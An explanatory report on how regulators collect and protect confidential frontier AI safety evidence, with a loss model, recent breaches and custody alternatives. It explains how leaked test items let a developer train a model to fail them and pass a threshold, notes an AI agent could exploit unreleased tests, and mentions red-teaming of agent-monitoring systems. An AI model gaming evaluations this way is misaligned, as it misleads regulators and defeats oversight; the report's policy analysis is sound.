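| Outside AI tool, in general | An official sent a file to an unapproved provider | Possibly network monitoring, if the official used a work device | An approved tool with limits on storage, access and training |

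## What frontier AI safety evidence do regulators receive, and what would its theft reveal?

Frontier AI developers have recently begun sending public bodies confidential evidence about their models, partly because new laws require it and partly by choice. The European Union asks for the most evidence.

### The European Model Report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) ("European AI law enters the test of practical enforcement"). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's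 rules for these models with fines.

Signatories promise to give the AI Office a Model Report on each such model by the time they release it. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the report has to include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the tests and tasks, the scoring, and the methods testers used to bring out the model's full abilities
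- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks
- every safety measure, with its limitations
- every security measure protecting the model, and any available reviews by outside security firms
- a high-level account of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months.

The developer also has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer can remove anything from the summary that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information, and the removed material roughly indicates what a thief would gain from the full report.

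Some evidence stays with the developer until the AI Office asks for it. The developer must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must instead report how it plans to comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

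### Secrecy and security under the AI Act

Article 78 of the Act requires recipients of this information to keep it confidential and to have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures", according to the Code's introductory note on transparency (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). The article also limits authorities to requesting data they strictly need and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers public and national security as well as trade secrets.

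Article 78's "adequate" standard is flexible. It does not prescribe encryption, separate storage or a deletion date, so the protection of a Model Report depends mostly on how the AI Office handles it. Developers must file through a platform called EU SEND, which the European Commission says ensures the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of submissions. A secure platform protects a report during submission, but officials can make more copies once they have it, as the OCC's mailboxes showed. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 staff work on AI safety, so a few dozen people probably have a professional reason to open these reports.

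Evidence can also leave the Commission lawfully. If the Commission moves towards fining a developer, that developer can ask to see the file, which may contain documents from other companies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) normally allows a limited number of the developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read those documents unredacted, under terms that forbid them to pass anything on. The Commission can make them read the most sensitive files on its own premises and, in exceptional cases, refuse access altogether. This is a reasonable way to let a company defend itself, but it can put a rival's confidential documents on a law firm's computers.

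The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate models. When it consulted on a draft of the regulation, the trade association CCIA Europe (2026) complained that the draft neglected security. It wanted experts to delete material when their contracts ended, and criticised the draft for letting one expert evaluate several competing developers. The final regulation applies the security and deletion duties of Article 78 to the experts, but it still does not forbid one expert from evaluating competing developers, so a small supplier could hold the secrets of several companies.

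### Do regulators receive the model itself?

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's output filters, and can often train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Developers do not normally submit weights. The Code does not include them in the Model Report or in the records that developers must keep for the AI Office. California's law requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but not to submit the weights themselves.

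The exception is in Europe, where the July 2026 regulation lets the Commission, if it decides to evaluate a model itself, demand access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure the model runs on, as far as this suits the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator could examine the weights on the developer's own servers without receiving a copy, but the regulation does not rule out a copy and leaves the technical means of access to each decision. CCIA Europe had asked that the Commission test models through an ordinary programming interface where possible and treat deeper access as a last resort.

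The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German site Heise. It is unclear whether these environments will connect to models on developers' servers or hold copies of them. If they hold copies, the Commission would have to protect the model weights. Until now it has relied on negotiated access to American models, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*.

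The regulation also lets the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This makes sense because the logs would show the developer the Commission's secret test questions. But CCIA Europe argued that developers need logs to monitor security, and the chemical security breach supports its point. If an intruder used the Commission's access to a model while logging was off, the developer might have no record of it. CCIA Europe suggested controlled test environments that would keep the logs while protecting the questions.

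### Questions about how developers prevent theft

The Commission began using its new powers by asking companies for information. A spokesman said more than 30 AI companies had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 26 August 2026).

Euractiv, a Brussels news site, gave a different breakdown. According to a summary of its report in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, and the security questions went separately to selected developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how these developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, and how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access they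 give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them and that several Chinese firms had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It is still unclear how many companies had to answer the security questions.

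Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies by 11 October, so it probably holds accounts from several leading developers of how they guard their weights. The level of detail in these accounts is not public. A developer could have answered with a general description of its policies or with a diagram of its network, and a thief would learn far more from the diagram.

### California's shorter filings

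California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, about three months later. California's law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its requirements for safety evidence apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

California relies more on publication than the EU does. Large developers must publish their rules for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) allows them to redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not require them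 to send the redacted passages to the state, so a thief would have to steal those from the developer.

Companies send the state two kinds of document in confidence. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The report can consist of the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Both kinds of document are exempt from the state's public records law, as are reports from employees who raise concerns.

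The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to reports on internal use to staff "with a specific need to know" and protect them from unauthorised access. This duty does not clearly extend to reports of incidents involving a model that is already on sale. The office or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but each transfer creates another copy.

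From 2027, the office will also publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. There are few large developers, so readers may sometimes be able to guess which one was involved.

### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, so a developer that distrusts either body's security can withdraw. Stock exchanges could do the same when SEC inspectors arrived with unencrypted laptops.

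In this kind of testing, the developer usually lets officials use the model remotely instead of giving them a copy. Officials send it questions or tasks and record what it does. They may also receive documents, such as an explanation of how a safeguard works. The institutes also create sensitive evidence themselves, including test questions and notes on which attacks succeeded. An institute can therefore hold evidence of a serious weakness in a developer's product even if the developer submitted no documents about it.

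The agreements are largely private, so outsiders can't easily tell how long an institute keeps this material or whom it must warn after a breach. CAISI's staff are federal employees, so the Trade Secrets Act should cover at least part of what they learn.

### What each kind of evidence is worth to a thief

The time spans in this table are rough estimates, based on what a developer or regulator would have to change after a theft.

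| Evidence | Who would want it | How long it stays harmful | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline scores | Investors, rivals, journalists | Usually until release | Mostly, by publishing them |
| Detailed dangerous-capability results | People planning misuse, foreign states | Months for facts about one model, years for dangerous content | No |
| Known safeguard weaknesses | Anyone trying to misuse the model | Days to months, or longer if there is no known fix | Future misuse often can be stopped, past misuse can't |
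| Descriptions of how weights are protected | States, criminal groups, rivals | Months to years | Partly, by changing the defences before anyone takes the weights |
| Unreleased test items | Developers facing the test | As long as testers use them | Only by writing new ones |
| Incident reports | Attackers, rivals, litigants, journalists | Until the flaw is fixed, but years for personal details | The flaw usually can be fixed, the exposure of victims can't |

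A single Model Report can contain most of these. Developers have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them. Each update lists what changed and why. By comparing two versions, a thief could see which weaknesses the developer had fixed and which remained.

Headline scores are the closest equivalent to the earnings figures stolen from EDGAR, since they could move a listed company's share price until it publishes them. A developer can file its Model Report on the day of release, which leaves a thief little time to trade on the scores. California's summaries of internal use could be more revealing because they may cover a model that the developer won't release for months, or ever.

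Some of the information in detailed dangerous-capability results would stay useful to a thief much longer than the rest. A finding that a model can help with one difficult stage of a cyberattack matters mainly while people can use that model or a similar one. But the samples of the model's answers may include the help itself, and a technique can keep working after the developer has retired the model. The methods that testers used to bring out the model's abilities may also work on later models, including openly released ones with weak safeguards. The Code gives developers no general right to redact hazardous answers from the samples. Many evaluations only ask multiple-choice questions, though, and a thief would learn much less from their samples.

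If a description of a safeguard weakness is stolen, the harm depends on how quickly the developer can respond. A company that runs the model on its own servers may be able to adjust an output filter within hours of learning about the theft. A weakness in the model's training can take much longer to fix. If the model was openly released, anyone who has downloaded it can keep using the version without the fix. An attack that exploits the weakness may also work on other companies' models, and their developers might not know about the theft.

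A description of how a developer protects its weights is most like the chemical plants' security plans. It covers office buildings, data centres and staff roles, which change slowly, and it could help a thief reach the weights, which are far more valuable than the document. The Code defines one type of attacker as a team roughly equal to ten experienced professionals, spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. An accurate account of the target's defences could save such a team weeks of investigation. An outside security review would help the team even more if it listed problems that the developer had not yet fixed. The developer could change its defences after a breach, at some expense, but it could not get the weights back if someone had already used the description to copy them.

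Stolen test items also make future evidence less reliable. In a hypothetical test of 200 dangerous tasks, a model completes tasks 50% of the time. A developer that wants the model to look safe obtains 60 of the tasks and trains the model to fail them. The model now completes none of those 60 and half of the other 140, so its score drops to 35%. If the regulator only worries about scores above 40%, the model passes, although it is almost as dangerous as before. A developer could also do this by accident if somebody posts the tasks online and they end up in its training data.

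The Model Report requires only descriptions and samples, so it does not normally include complete sets of test items. But under the Code, one way for developers to show that others can reproduce a result is to give the AI Office evaluation data and code. A regulator that runs its own tests must protect those too, and their theft would affect every developer whose models it tests with them.

A stolen incident report is often most dangerous when it is new, because the developer may still be repairing the flaw and a thief could use the report to repeat the attack. Under the Code, developers must send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harms to health, rights, property or the environment.

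The first report can omit the root cause analysis, which covers the inputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. The developer can add the analysis in later updates or in the final report, which is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. This gives the developer time to fix the flaw before describing it in full, though the first report must still set out the chain of events.

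Early incident reports are also easy to misread, like EMA's November emails about the vaccine. A developer might suspect its model of causing a power failure and report this within two days, then find a week later that a faulty cable caused it. Anyone who had stolen only the first report could publish it as proof that the model was responsible. The Commission's reporting template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but readers of a leaked copy may not know that.

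## Does gathering AI safety evidence at a regulator create a new target?

A regulator that collects safety evidence from AI developers creates a new target, because each submission is another copy that thieves could steal. The extra copies modestly raise the expected number of files stolen each year, but they greatly raise the chance that thieves get every developer's file at once.

### The dispute over a 2024 American proposal

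In 2024, American companies and campaigners argued over whether gathering AI safety evidence at a regulator would create a new target, when the Commerce Department proposed that AI developers report to it every quarter. The proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security and covered developers of the most powerful models and owners of large computing clusters. The bureau could have asked how they protected their training runs and model weights, and how their models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It expected up to 15 companies to report.

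The bureau planned to collect the reports by email. In a letter dated 11 October 2024, SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, cited "recent breaches affecting government-held information" and asked for isolated storage with barriers to exfiltration. It objected to emailing an encrypted attachment and then emailing the password, since an intruder in the inbox would get both. At the time of the letter, an intruder already had access to the OCC's email, and the OCC had not yet noticed.

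SIIA suggested that the bureau might copy the portals through which software companies send security declarations to CISA. Less than four months earlier, CISA had told chemical companies about the intrusion into another of its portals.

*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA, 2024) made similar requests. The Defense Production Act already restricted the bureau's disclosure of the reports, but CCIA also wanted to know how the bureau would secure them. It asked the bureau to use a safer channel than email and to collect as little as possible.

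These associations had other reasons to want fewer reports. Both complained at length about paperwork in their letters, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual instead of quarterly reporting because it saw too little justification for quarterly reports. Security is a convenient objection for a company that dislikes oversight. Still, neither SIIA nor CCIA argued that the government should hold none of this information, and the safeguards they asked for were sensible.

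The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, took the opposite view on how much to collect, writing that the sensitivity of the data "should not be used as a reason to allow insufficient reporting or oversight". But it also thought that states might try to steal the reports, and that a leak about the security of computing clusters would be a large liability for the data centres. It proposed sorting the information into tiers, with the strictest protection for algorithmic secrets, the locations of model weights and details of cyber defences. Evaluation results would go in a middle tier that selected agencies could share.

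MIRI also wanted the bureau to ask for far more, including recent security incidents, near misses, new training methods and details of employees who had left after handling sensitive information. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that works on AI risk, asked for broader reporting on red-team results and safety practices in its *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*. These requests, from the groups most in favour of reporting, would have made the bureau's records more valuable to a thief.

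The bureau received only 50 comments, according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the bureau does not appear to have finalised the rule.

### What a second copy adds

The simplest argument that a regulator adds risk is that a file held by two organizations is only as safe as it is at the less secure one. A developer can spend heavily on security and still have its evidence exposed through an official's mailbox. Public bodies also struggle to hire security specialists. When the European Court of Auditors asked EU bodies what made cybersecurity difficult, the biggest challenge they reported was finding specialists, partly because private companies compete for them.

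Keeping several developers' files together also makes it possible to compare their defences, which no developer can do with its own file alone. A regulator with descriptions of five developers' defences can see which developer would be easiest to rob, and so can anyone who steals the descriptions. An attacker could similarly have used the chemical plants' surveys to choose a plant. Officials may also write the comparison down, for instance in a memo on which developer needs an inspection first.

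However, the developer already holds everything it submits, and outside evaluators and contractors hold some of it. A thief inside the developer's network might also reach the weights, the source code and the complete test records, and so would have little need for the regulator's copy. But a thief who cannot get into the developer's network may try the regulator next, as the newswire thieves turned to EDGAR.

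A submission is only a small part of what a developer has, but it may be easier for a thief to use. A test archive may contain thousands of dull transcripts, and a thief would have to search them for the few that matter. In a Model Report, the developer has already done much of that work, because it has to explain the results and list the limitations of its safety measures.

A regulator could also be better defended than the companies it supervises. Governments run separate networks for classified information, and so does the Commission, according to The Paypers' *European Commission contains cyberattack on mobile infrastructure* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the AI Office keeps any Model Reports on that network.

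### An illustrative loss model

The figures in this model are invented, only to show how the risks combine. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance a year of losing their safety evidence to a thief. A regulator holds copies of all five files and has a 2% chance of losing them all in a breach. Suppose these events are also independent, so a theft in one place doesn't change the chance of a theft elsewhere.

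Without the regulator, a given file has a 95% chance of staying safe for the year. With the regulator, both copies have to stay safe, and the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. The chance of losing the file therefore rises from 5% to 6.9%. Across all five developers, the expected number of files lost rises from 0.25 to 0.345 a year, or from one every four years to about one every three.

Adding the regulator raises the chance of losing at least one file in a year only slightly, from 22.6% to 24.2%, but it raises the chance of losing all five in the same year from about 3 in 10 million to about 2%. Without the regulator, thieves would have to succeed at all five developers, a chance of 0.05⁵, whereas a single breach of the regulator would expose every file.

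If *n* is the number of developers, *p* is each developer's yearly risk and *r* is the regulator's, the regulator adds *n*(1 − *p*)*r* to the expected losses. With five developers at 5% risk each and a regulator at 2%, that is 5 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.095 files a year. The regulator's risk would have to reach about 5.3%, slightly more than a developer's, to double the expected losses.

Other assumptions give quite different results:

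| Assumption | Chance of losing a given developer's file | Expected files lost a year | Chance of losing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy at the regulator | 5% | 0.25 | 3 in 10 million |
| Regulator's risk is 2% | 6.9% | 0.345 | 2% |
| Regulator's risk grows to 10% | 14.5% | 0.725 | 10% |
| Regulator's risk is 2%, but it holds only a fifth of each file | 6.9%, including partial losses | 0.269 | 2%, mostly partial losses |
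| Five compartments, each with a 2% risk | 6.9% | 0.345 | Under 2 in a million |
| Five compartments with a shared weak point | 6.9% | 0.345 | 0.5% |
| Developers share a weak point, no copy at the regulator | 5% | 0.25 | 1% |
| Developers share a weak point, regulator's risk is 2% | 6.9% | 0.345 | 3% |

The 10% row is for a regulator that attracts more attacks as its collection of files becomes more valuable. Each file adds two percentage points to the risk of a breach, so five files bring it to 10%. Collecting from more developers then makes a breach more likely and increases the number of files it would expose. With ten developers instead of five, the regulator would add four times as much to the expected losses.

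If developers submit only a fifth of each file, and every fifth is equally harmful if stolen, a breach at the regulator does as much harm as the theft of one whole file instead of five. If the submitted fifth contains half of what a thief could use, the expected loss is about 0.30 instead of 0.27.

A compartment is a separately locked part of a holding, so access to one compartment gives no access to the rest. Splitting the files into five compartments leaves expected losses unchanged if each compartment has the same 2% annual risk that the whole holding had. Small breaches become more common, with an intruder opening at least one compartment in 9.6% of years, but the chance of losing everything at once nearly disappears.

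That benefit depends on the compartments having no shared weak point. In the row with one, 0.5 percentage points of the 2% risk come from something that opens every compartment, such as an administrator's account. The chance of losing all five files is then about 0.5%, thousands of times higher than with fully separate compartments. The OCC's service account was such a weak point, because one login gave access to many officials' mailboxes.

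### Where the model misleads

The figure of 3 in 10 million is almost certainly too low for real companies, because their risks are not independent. Developers may use the same file-transfer product or hire the same evaluators. Suppose there is a 1% chance a year that a shared supplier exposes all five developers' material, and that this is included in each developer's 5% risk. The chance that all five developers' material is exposed is then about 1% before the regulator collects anything and about 3% afterwards. Tripling the risk is serious, but it is far less than the roughly 64,000-fold increase that the original assumptions implied.

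The regulator's risk can also overlap with the developers'. If a flaw in a product they both use exposes the same file at both places in the same week, the second theft adds little. In the extreme case, where the regulator loses only files that the developers have already lost, its copies would not increase the number of files stolen, but they would still let a thief get everything in one place.

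The model counts every file as equally harmful and leaves out what a thief could learn by comparing files. It also leaves out the purpose of collecting the evidence. If a regulator finds weaknesses in a developer's defences and gets the developer to fix them, the developer's own risk may fall. If that risk fell from 5% to 3%, the chance of losing a given file would be 4.9%, slightly below the original 5%, even with a second copy at the regulator. The chance of losing all five files would still be about 2%, so a regulator that does its job well could make each developer safer on average and still leave a small chance of a much larger loss.

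### The security record of EU institutions

In 2022, the European Court of Auditors judged EU bodies' cybersecurity preparedness inadequate. It surveyed 65 bodies and found that significant incidents had risen more than tenfold between 2018 and 2021. Between the start of 2015 and early 2021, 34% of the bodies had no internal or external IT security audit. More than 20% had no encrypted email service.

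These averages include some tiny organisations, whereas the AI Office belongs to the much larger Commission. The Commission had full-time security specialists and, of the seven bodies the auditors examined closely, was the only one with structured procedures for checking compliance with its own security rules. But only five of its departments were using the tool for these checks, so its IT department had no overview of the whole institution, and a file's security could depend on which department held it.

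The auditors also warned that attackers could break into a poorly protected EU body to reach a better protected one, because the bodies share networks and exchange information daily. An attacker looking for AI safety evidence might therefore start at a body other than the AI Office.

The auditors recommended binding rules, and the EU adopted them in December 2023 as Regulation 2023/2841. The regulation required every EU body to set up a framework for managing cyber risks by April 2025, assess its own cybersecurity maturity by July, put security measures in place by September and approve a cybersecurity plan by January 2026. A board drawn from the EU institutions monitors progress and governs CERT-EU, their shared cybersecurity service. There seems to be no public scorecard that developers could use to check the Commission's progress, and its plan could be poor even if it was approved on time.

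### Attacks on the Commission in 2026

The last of those deadlines was 8 January 2026. On 30 January the Commission found traces of an intruder in the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. The Paypers reports that the attack may have exposed names and phone numbers, and that the Commission contained it within nine hours.

On 24 March the Commission discovered another intrusion, this time in the cloud infrastructure that hosts its Europa.eu website. It confirmed that the attackers had taken data, according to TechRadar's *European Commission confirms platform data breach* (2026). The attackers claimed to have 350 gigabytes. The Commission did not describe the files, but said that its internal systems were unaffected.

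The attack that the European Commission detected on 22 October reached internal systems. The Commission confirmed it four days later but told the public only on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, writes that the attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days.

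The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, first said that investigators had no evidence of a breach "affecting Commission staff as a whole" (Help Net Security, *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems*, 2026). Four days later he announced that intruders had taken personal data from EU Academy, a training website for people outside the Commission. The data included names and email addresses (ABC News, *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack*, 2026). The Commission suspended access to the site (Kovacs, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*, 2026). The two statements are compatible because the first covered only staff, but readers who took it to mean that nothing had been stolen were wrong, as were readers who took the SEC's first statement on EDGAR the same way.

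The attacker's identity is unconfirmed. Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) relied on two unnamed sources, according to The News International's *China-linked hackers suspected in major EU Commission cyberattack* (2026). Regnier declined to say who was responsible, and on 23 November he would not confirm that the Commission had brought the attack under control.

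By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing AI developers' replies to its information requests, which asked some of them how they protect their models from theft. It detected the intruders 11 days later. Nobody has reported that the intruders reached those replies or any Model Report, and the systems named in the press mostly concern staff and training. But Regnier would not say which services the attackers had targeted, so outsiders cannot rule out that they reached this material.

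The Commission had three publicly known intrusions in one year, so a 2% annual risk may be optimistic for the institution as a whole. But the model uses the risk to the AI Office's evidence, which can't be calculated from these attacks, because an institution with many systems can lose a training website's user list while its most sensitive files stay safe.

### Breaches at AI developers

AI developers have lost information too. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. As in the larger OCC breach, staff messages contained information that was also held in better-protected systems. OpenAI told its employees at the time but not the public.

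Contractors have been another weak point. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had copied data from Mixpanel, a company it used for web analytics. The data included the names and email addresses of some OpenAI API customers. OpenAI said its own systems were not involved, as Ofcom had said of its systems after the MOVEit attack.

Insiders steal from AI companies as well as from regulators. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Those secrets were probably far more useful to a rival than a summary of safety tests would have been.

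None of these cases is a known theft of evaluation evidence, and they are too few to show whether 5% is a reasonable figure for a developer. They also can't show whether developers are safer than regulators, because comparing the known cases would partly measure which group is better at keeping breaches quiet. The public learned about the OpenAI intrusion more than a year late and about the October attack on the Commission four weeks late, both times from the press.

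### AI agents as intruders

The Commission confirmed that the October attackers used a publicly available AI tool, which Politico identified as ARTEX, a program for finding weaknesses in computer systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026), ARTEX coordinates several AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and can connect them to large language models. The developers' original repository went offline in October after reports of misuse, but copies remain available. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX.

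In early November, CERT-EU warned that it had seen AI-driven activity against the EU bodies it protects and thought ARTEX was highly likely to be involved, according to Help Net Security. A regulator may therefore have to protect its evidence from the kind of system it describes. An agent trying to do well on a safety test could also benefit from seeing the regulator's unreleased test items, though no case of this at a regulator is publicly known.

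Older risk estimates are probably too low. The European Court of Auditors' evidence ends in October 2021, when breaking into a well-defended institution took skilled people a lot of time. Attackers had to choose their targets, and an obscure office with a few technical reports might not have been worth the effort. If AI agents do much of the work, attackers can try many more targets, including ones they know little about. CERT-EU expects ARTEX to bring "more frequent, faster, and more scalable automated attacks with a higher success rate".

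Suppose AI tools triple each breach risk in the illustrative model, to 15% a year for each developer and 6% for the regulator. The expected loss from the developers alone would be 0.75 files a year, and the regulator's copies would raise it to about one. The chance of losing all five files in a year would be about 6%. The actual increase in risk may be larger or smaller. The assumption that breaches are independent also becomes harder to defend, because attackers can use the same tool against the regulator and all five developers in the same week.

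Defenders can use AI too. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU have been using it to search EU systems for weaknesses, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană confirmă că atacul cibernetic a compromis date personale* ("European Commission confirms that the cyberattack compromised personal data"), a Romanian report that draws on Politico. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the Commission, and Piotr Serafin, the budget commissioner, told staff after the October attack that people could not respond fast enough to attackers working at machine speed. A regulator that finds and fixes its flaws before attackers do could end up safer, but one with old software and slow approvals will probably do worse.

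### No reported theft so far

As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported a theft of AI safety evidence from a regulator. This is mildly reassuring at best, because most of these collections are very new and the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August. Even with a 10% annual risk of a breach, a regulator would have a 90% chance of avoiding one in its first year.

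A thief who stole a description of how a developer guards its weights would have reason to keep the theft secret, and might not use the description for months. If the weights were later stolen, investigators would probably start with the developer's own network. Unless the regulator had kept good records of who opened its files, they might never learn that the thief had used them to plan the theft.

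## Can a regulator check the evidence without keeping a copy?

A regulator can check much of a developer's safety evidence while the developer keeps custody of it. Custody means physical or cryptographic control of evidence, as distinct from permission to look at it. If an official reads a security plan at the company's office without taking a copy, a later breach of the regulator won't expose the plan. But the regulator then has to rely on the company to keep the plan, unaltered, until it is needed again.

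### Reading the file at the company

In the simplest arrangement, an official asks to see a document, such as an outside firm's review of the developer's security. The developer opens it on a computer with no internet connection, in a room where visitors can't bring phones. The official reads it, questions the staff responsible and writes notes. The regulator keeps the notes but no copy of the document.

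Even if a regulator keeps no copy of a company's security review, an official's notes can reveal confidential details. If the official writes that 14 people share one password to the servers that store the model weights, a thief who obtains the notes has little need for the review. The official could instead write "serious access problem, page 31, repair due in June". That note is safer to store, but it is of little use as evidence if the company later loses the page.

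Arms inspectors have worked partly without keeping copies since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit civilian plants, where they may see processes that competitors would like to copy. Under the treaty's Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs and must remove as little confidential material as possible. Photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for one plant may stay locked up there. The OPCW must store the data it does hold in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant, as far as verification allows.

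The OPCW is a target too. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had parked a car full of equipment for hacking wireless networks beside its headquarters. Breaking into the headquarters network would not have let an intruder read plans kept in a locked cabinet at a plant abroad.

The precedent fits AI imperfectly, because a developer can edit a log file in seconds, far more easily than a chemical company can rebuild its pipework before the inspectors return. Regulators therefore have a good reason to keep the right to take a copy, as American bank supervisors did in 2026.

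### Evaluators inside the developer

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months, ideally with access close to an employee's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic") reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to host them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). All these commitments are voluntary.

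The companies and the evaluators then argued over publication. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring them from working at two developers at once. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

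On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of three tiers, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

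OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It is offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. Under terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

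This falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. Staff messages matter because people often mention a worry in them before anyone puts it in a report, as the EMA emails showed.

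Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI pick their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic named Accenture's AI business as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

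Evaluators who depend on a company for access can still criticise it. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). METR says one of its employees also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A regulator could use such findings without holding the evidence behind them, but it would be trusting an evaluator the developer had selected. The regulator could also send its own staff to check the evidence at the company.

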